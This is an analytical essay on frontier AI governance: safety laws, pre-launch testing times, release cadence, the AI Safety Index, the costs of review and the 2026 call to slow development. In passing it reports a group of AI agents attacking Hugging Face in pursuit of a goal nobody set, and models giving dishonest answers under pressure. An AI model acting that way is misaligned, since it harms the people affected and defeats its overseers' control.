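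Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could give assessors the common rules on access and publication that OpenAI says are missing. It is less clear whether it could discipline a founding member, since the three companies could presumably leave.

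### What the law requires

| Rules | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
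| EU Code of Practice | Open for signature since 2025 | Assign responsibility for severe risks; judge them against written criteria; report to the EU's AI Office |

The American dates and deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for the audits come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a trivial sum for the largest companies, so publicity and the risk of further lawsuits probably deter them more.

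California's law requires a large developer's framework to describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out, and how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The developer must also publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. xAI published Grok 4's system card six weeks after the model's release, a delay that would break the law today.

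The European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to satisfy the Act if they offer the most advanced models in Europe. Signatories generally have to involve independent evaluators as well as their own staff. The European Commission can fine companies and, if necessary, require them to withdraw a model.

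Even a company that prefers few constraints therefore needs a written framework, a way to report incidents and some protection for employees who raise concerns. None of these laws gives internal reviewers a veto. A company could comply by publishing and following a framework that lets its chief executive decide alone. The American laws also let each company set its own thresholds, and impose no general duty to pause at a given level of danger. The European code comes closest to such a duty, because signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves.

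The three state laws also focus on catastrophes. They would have done little about Grok's sexualised images or a chatbot that encourages a teenager's despair. Those harms fall under consumer protection, online safety and other laws.

### Who gains from writing the rules

Large developers have helped shape many of these proposals, and critics suspect that these companies benefit from the result. An annual audit costs OpenAI very little relative to its revenue but could be a serious expense for a company a hundredth of its size. Rules modelled on what the leading developers already do also require them to change little. If customers or governments came to expect approval from the planned standards body, its three founders would set conditions for their competitors.

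OpenAI answers that the strictest duties should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier, not to startups. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's head of global affairs backs all three state laws, as well as California bills to designate qualified assessors and regulate AI auditors. Revenue thresholds like New York's weaken the objection about small companies, but they help less for a mid-sized developer that is growing towards the threshold, or for one that publishes its weights and could not meet a standard designed around monitoring users.

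The large companies also disagree too much to look like a single lobby. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic wants a government agency with the power to block a dangerous release, while Google wants developers to certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Google wants established audit firms to start by checking whether a company followed its own process. In 2023, Microsoft proposed licences for advanced models and data centres. Meta's main policy statement does not mention outside audits. Several of these positions suit the companies that hold them. A large cloud provider, for instance, is well placed to obtain a data-centre licence.

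One of Anthropic's proposals, assigning assessors to companies at random, would somewhat reduce its own control. Assessors could criticise a redaction without worrying about the next contract, and developers could not keep choosing the reviewers they found easiest to work with. Someone would still have to decide who belongs in the pool, and if the planned standards body did this, the developers would collectively be choosing their assessors again.

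## What each style costs in speed and gains in control

An outside tester who needs three weeks with a model can delay its launch by that long, and a competitor may well release its own model in that time. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the testing prevents and who would have suffered it. Developers publish little about either, or about how long their reviews take, so outsiders have to rely on leaks, surveys and release dates.

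### Testing time before launch

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

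Both sides may be right. A program can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, so a shorter test may cover the same ground. But some dangers take time to find, however fast the software runs. One GPT-4 tester told the *Financial Times* that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unfair, because GPT-4 was a new generation and many later releases were smaller advances.

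In a more recent survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that the longest continuous access any outside tester had before launch was between two and three weeks, for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro respectively. That is longer than a few days, but it doesn't show that OpenAI reversed the cut, because it covers only the outside group with the longest access, not the typical tester. No developer regularly publishes how long its own staff spent testing a model. According to public dates, about four weeks passed between the first alarming result for GPT-6 Astra and its release, in a case that OpenAI treated as exceptional.

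In the survey, Meta said the outside tests were finished before most of its staff could use the model, while OpenAI said they were finished afterwards. Finishing later avoids delaying OpenAI's own researchers, but the results arrive too late to influence the decision about internal use.

Developers seem to drop the slowest kind of test first. A human uplift trial, which compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help, can take months. The institute found that none of the nine developers it examined had run one on its flagship model. Some outside testing has also moved to after launch. OpenAI ran a bounty programme for GPT-5.5 from 23 April to 22 June 2026 and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got past its biology safeguards. Outsiders therefore had about three times as long to attack the released model as the best-placed tester had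 before launch. Testing after launch is sensible for a filter that OpenAI can repair within days, but much less so for a danger it cannot undo.

### Late documents and frequent releases

When a developer publishes a system card after launch, people use the model without knowing what the developer found in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon offered it to free users, but didn't publish the first model card until mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Google said that the release was experimental and that documentation would come with general availability. That would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred people, but anyone with a Google account could use this model. Google also said it had tested the model before release, so the late card doesn't prove late testing, but without the card nobody outside the company could check.

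By late 2026, three weeks was a long time. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, an average of one every 16 days after the first (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The first, Gemini 4 Argon, went to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026), and Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on 13 October (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon also went to selected users first, on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Gemini 4 Neon was open to the public from its first day, 18 November.

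*'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neon had replaced Argon in the Gemini app by the next day. Argon had been generally available for about five weeks. If Google had taken as long to publish Argon's documentation as xAI took to publish Grok 4's, it would have appeared after most users had moved to a different model.

OpenAI was slower to release its top models. TMTPost's *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* counts 75 days before the next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived in November. During that time OpenAI paused its training for the second time and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It still had a new model to sell, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which was on the market by the end of September.

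These intervals are poor evidence of how long any review took. Neon scored only one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, and a small improvement may need less testing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also notes that Google had gone more than seven months without a new model above its cheaper Flash class, so Google may have spent much of that time testing several models at once. A developer that reviews every model for six weeks can still launch one every 16 days if it runs two or three reviews at once. Each model arrives six weeks later than it could have, but the company releases just as many. Overlapping reviews require more reviewers, and if the company speeds up its launches without hiring any, each model gets less attention.

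### The AI Safety Index as a measure of control

Control is harder to measure than speed. The broadest attempt is the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, in which seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. They gave each company a letter grade in each of six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute converted the grades to numbers from 0 to 4.3 and averaged them.

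The table shows the overall scores, two of the six grades, and results from two sets of automated tests that the reviewers also saw. Stanford's HELM Safety checks whether a model refuses requests involving harms such as violence or fraud, and higher scores are better. The Center for AI Safety's collection includes tests of lying under pressure and of resistance to attacks on AI agents, and lower scores are better. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are Chinese developers. The institute did not grade Microsoft.

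| Company | Overall score | Safety framework | Current harms | HELM Safety | Center for AI Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B- | 0.96 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | 0.97 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 0.87 | 57.7 |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D- | No result | No result |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | 0.81 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | 0.98 | 56.3 |
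| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | 0.87 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 0.80 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.67 | 69.3 |

OpenAI's number is more useful than its overall letter grade, which the institute gives as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

Companies with better frameworks also tend to have better-behaved models, but only at the two ends of the table. Alibaba has no published framework but has the best HELM result. xAI did better than Google on the second set of tests and equalled it on the first. Google's HELM average seems to leave out a bias test on which Gemini scored zero, perhaps because it answered in the wrong format. On MASK, the honesty test that xAI once used as a safety limit, Grok 4.3 gave dishonest answers 48 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54 percent, a rate that would have failed xAI's limit.

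Yet xAI received an F for current harms, largely because of Grok's sexualised images. The tests consisted of prepared questions for a language model, so they would not have revealed anything about an image tool that edited strangers' photographs on request. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a company controls its products.

The index has other limits, several of which the institute acknowledges. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, and the institute could not verify it. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Not every reviewer graded every area. Reviewers also decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, so two of them could grade the same evidence differently, and nobody could reconstruct why.

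A company can also raise its score by disclosing more, without making any model safer. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. Of the four for governance and accountability, three are about whistleblowing and none directly measures whether anyone can stop a launch, although the section on safety frameworks covers some of that. A ranking by current harms alone would put Meta below Z.ai and Alibaba instead of above them. Still, rewarding disclosure has some justification, because outsiders have no reason to assume that hidden test results are good.

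Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also points out that the institute that publishes the grades has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Mistral, which ranked last, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add whatever controls they need, and that it is also dangerous to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable objection to the framework grades, but it does not explain why Mistral's model had the worst results of the eight on the automated tests.

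The index is most useful for showing large differences. The gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is too small to support much of a conclusion, but different reviewers would probably still find a gap between either of them and Mistral.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a three-week review costs a developer $100 million a week in delayed sales, or $300 million in total, and might prevent a disaster costing $20 billion. The review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the disaster by at least 1.5 percentage points, because 1.5 percent of $20 billion is $300 million. A reduction from 4 percent to 2 percent, for example, would be enough.

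But the developer would probably not pay for the whole disaster. Many victims of a large cyberattack, for instance, could never prove which model the attacker had used. If the developer bears a tenth of the loss, or $2 billion, the review has to lower the chance of disaster by 15 percentage points for the company to break even. Few products carry even a 15 percent risk, so by this calculation the company would almost never hold the review.

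A review that lowers the chance by 5 percentage points costs $300 million and prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, so it is well worth doing for society. But the company would bear only $100 million of that loss, so the review leaves it $200 million worse off. Managers who count only the company's own money would therefore have reason to skip the review, even if they were neither reckless nor cynical.

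All of these figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Nobody knows how much a given review lowers the chance of a disaster. The cost of delay is also uncertain. Some lost sales go to a competitor, which is no loss to society, but customers who would have benefited from the new model lose something that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. A disaster might also destroy a company's reputation or lead governments to shut down the whole industry, and either would raise the developer's share above a tenth.

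By the same arithmetic, a long review is a waste if the chance of the disaster is only 0.1 percent. Even a perfect review would then prevent an expected loss of just $20 million, which is what about a day and a half of delay costs. This supports long reviews for a few dangerous models and quick checks for the rest, and capability thresholds are meant to separate the two groups. A shorter review also makes sense when a mistake can be undone, because the loss is smaller.

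Competition makes the gap worse. Suppose that $70 million of the $100 million lost each week comes from customers leaving for a rival's newer model. If every rival also waits three weeks, those customers stay, and the review costs the company only $90 million. Since the company bears a tenth of the loss, it now breaks even if the review lowers the chance by 4.5 points. The review that lowered the chance by 5 points now leaves the company $10 million better off, whereas it would have lost $200 million by acting alone.

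This helps explain why companies write clauses about competitors into their frameworks, and why the institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own. It also gives their leaders a selfish reason, besides any fear they feel, to want everyone to slow down.

### The September 2026 call for a slower pace

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of four rival developers endorsed slower development within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in the morning, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed by lunchtime. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Staff at these companies had already pushed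 for something similar. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, describes a letter on pacing the frontier that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to take enough time to align and protect each model, with outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask them to stop training. His two reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had set them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

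Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models misbehave in ways that staff can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is the best part of his case, since a delay is justified only if someone uses the time.

Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is for evaluators to work inside Anthropic, which the company committed to allow whatever its rivals did. The second is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is for governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei concedes that the second step is legally awkward because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and he wants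 governments to help with this.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down immediately without waiting for a law. If they did not, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt. The companies could reasonably reply, based on the break-even example, that a review that is manageable when everyone waits can be ruinous for a company that waits alone. Anthropic had made a related point, that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting a wider debate (quoted from another publication in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). But this reasoning would excuse any company from ever going first. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run in November met part of Sacks's challenge. Altman had also made a sacrifice, telling *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares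 to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Google's record since then is harder to reconcile with the call to slow down. It released the first Gemini 4 model 18 days after Hassabis endorsed the essay, and the other three within the following seven weeks. Nobody can tell from these releases whether Google kept its word, because it may have trained the models earlier, Amodei was concerned about the growth of capabilities rather than the number of launches, and the four leaders had not defined "slow". In July, the Future of Life Institute had criticised the same vagueness in earlier statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in favour of a possible pause. None of the companies explained what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide, and none offered to move first.

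China presents a more basic difficulty. Amodei accepts that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, the Chinese projects will overtake them. A rival outside the agreement would take some of the customers in the example, and a hostile government with the best models would be a danger in itself. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. It will be hard to negotiate an agreement that China regards as a trick to keep it behind.

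Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry set its own limits. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public when it proposed that everyone slow down, and Karpf notes that it was not worried enough to delay the offering. A shared pace tends to preserve the current ranking, which benefits the leader. Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside the companies will stay independent. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers earn, he expects them to apply for the engineers' jobs. He adds that supervisors inside banks have influence only because governments require them to be there.

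These are good reasons for governments to set and enforce the pace, but they don't show that the present pace is right, and a proposal can benefit its author and still be correct. In Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes the more practical criticism that outside testers cannot change what a company does unless someone also obliges it to fix the problems they find. The White House's Joint Commitment later that month set no limit on speed.

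A shared pace would also leave the larger part of the problem unsolved. In the example, it lowered the company's break-even point from 15 points to 4.5, but victims would still bear nine-tenths of the loss. Only liability, insurance or fines could shift that loss to the developer.

### The three styles compared

| | Institutional review | Product-level filtering | Minimal constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
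| Speed | Days to months before launch, less if reviews run alongside other work | Little delay before launch; some refused requests and extra computing afterwards | Almost no delay before launch; repairs, lawsuits and bans may follow |
| Reversibility | Can prevent harm that nobody could undo | Staff can correct a filter within hours, but only on models the company runs itself | Quick for a hosted product once someone complains; impossible for published weights |
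| Coverage of harms | Best for severe risks that tests can detect; weaker for gradual harm to users | Best for harm visible in a request, an image or an account; weak for internal use | Best for faults that users notice and report; worst for people who never chose the product |
| Dependence on trust | High: outsiders must trust reviewers and executives who meet in private | High: outsiders must trust the company's rules and its word that the filters are running | Lower for open weights, which anyone can inspect; high for a hosted product without published tests |

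The speed row makes minimal constraints look better than they are, because the cost of review comes before release and the cost of skipping it comes later. SpaceX set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, partly over Grok's images. At the example's $100 million a week, that would pay for more than five weeks of review, and an afternoon of hostile testing would probably have been enough to find the problem with the images.

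Filtering seems to be the least burdensome approach for most everyday harms, because many users share the burden of false alarms and monitoring. It can also make a review much shorter if reviewers have already examined the same filters on an earlier model and only need to check that they work on the new one.

Open weights complicate the last row, because people who no longer have to trust the developer must trust everyone who downloads the model.

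### Does more review go with fewer incidents?

A simple count of public incidents does not establish that review causes accidents, even though OpenAI has more formal review than Mistral and more reported incidents. OpenAI has an advisory group, a board committee with power over releases and some of the most detailed rules in the industry. Its record also includes the Hugging Face attack and dozens of lawsuits. Mistral has no full framework and hardly any reported incidents.

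The number of users explains part of the difference in incident counts. Suppose one company has 500 million users and 100 serious incidents in a year, while another has 10 million users and four incidents. The first has 25 times as many incidents, but its rate is 0.2 per million users, half that of the second. The number of users is the wrong basis for comparing accidents inside a company. Hours of unsupervised work by AI agents would be better, but developers do not publish that figure.

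Disclosure distorts the count in the same direction. If the smaller company in the example notices only one incident in four, its true rate is 1.6 per million, eight times the larger company's. OpenAI's record looks worse because it monitors its agents closely. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers faced this problem when they graded whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where they found no reported cases of retaliation. Some noted the clean record, while others thought there was little to evaluate.

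Incidents depend partly on how capable a model is. A weaker model in the same badly isolated test would not have been able to break into Hugging Face. The companies with the most capable models have the most to review and the most that can go wrong, so reviews and incidents would rise together even if every review did some good. Incidents also lead to reviews. OpenAI wrote its November rules because of what had happened since July.

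Comparisons between similar products remove some of these problems. In the winter of 2025–26, OpenAI and Google offered image tools to far more people than Grok reached. People misused those tools too, but neither is known to have produced sexual images of real people on anything like Grok's scale. Neither user numbers nor capability can explain the difference. Part of it may be that Grok posted its images publicly, where researchers could count them. The comparison is fairly good evidence that refusals and filters prevent such harm, but it provides little evidence about launch committees.

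The record of incidents can settle almost nothing about severe risks. A company with a 10 percent risk of disaster per launch would still get through 20 launches without one about one time in eight. It would take roughly 200 launches without a disaster to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk per launch is below 1.5 percent, the reduction that would justify the review in the example. By then the early models would be long obsolete, and the risk would have changed.

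Everyday harms are frequent enough to measure. OpenAI has estimated what share of ChatGPT's users talk about suicide in a given week. If it also published how often the model handled those conversations badly before and after each change to its reviews and filters, outsiders could compare results for the same product without having to guess about differences between companies.
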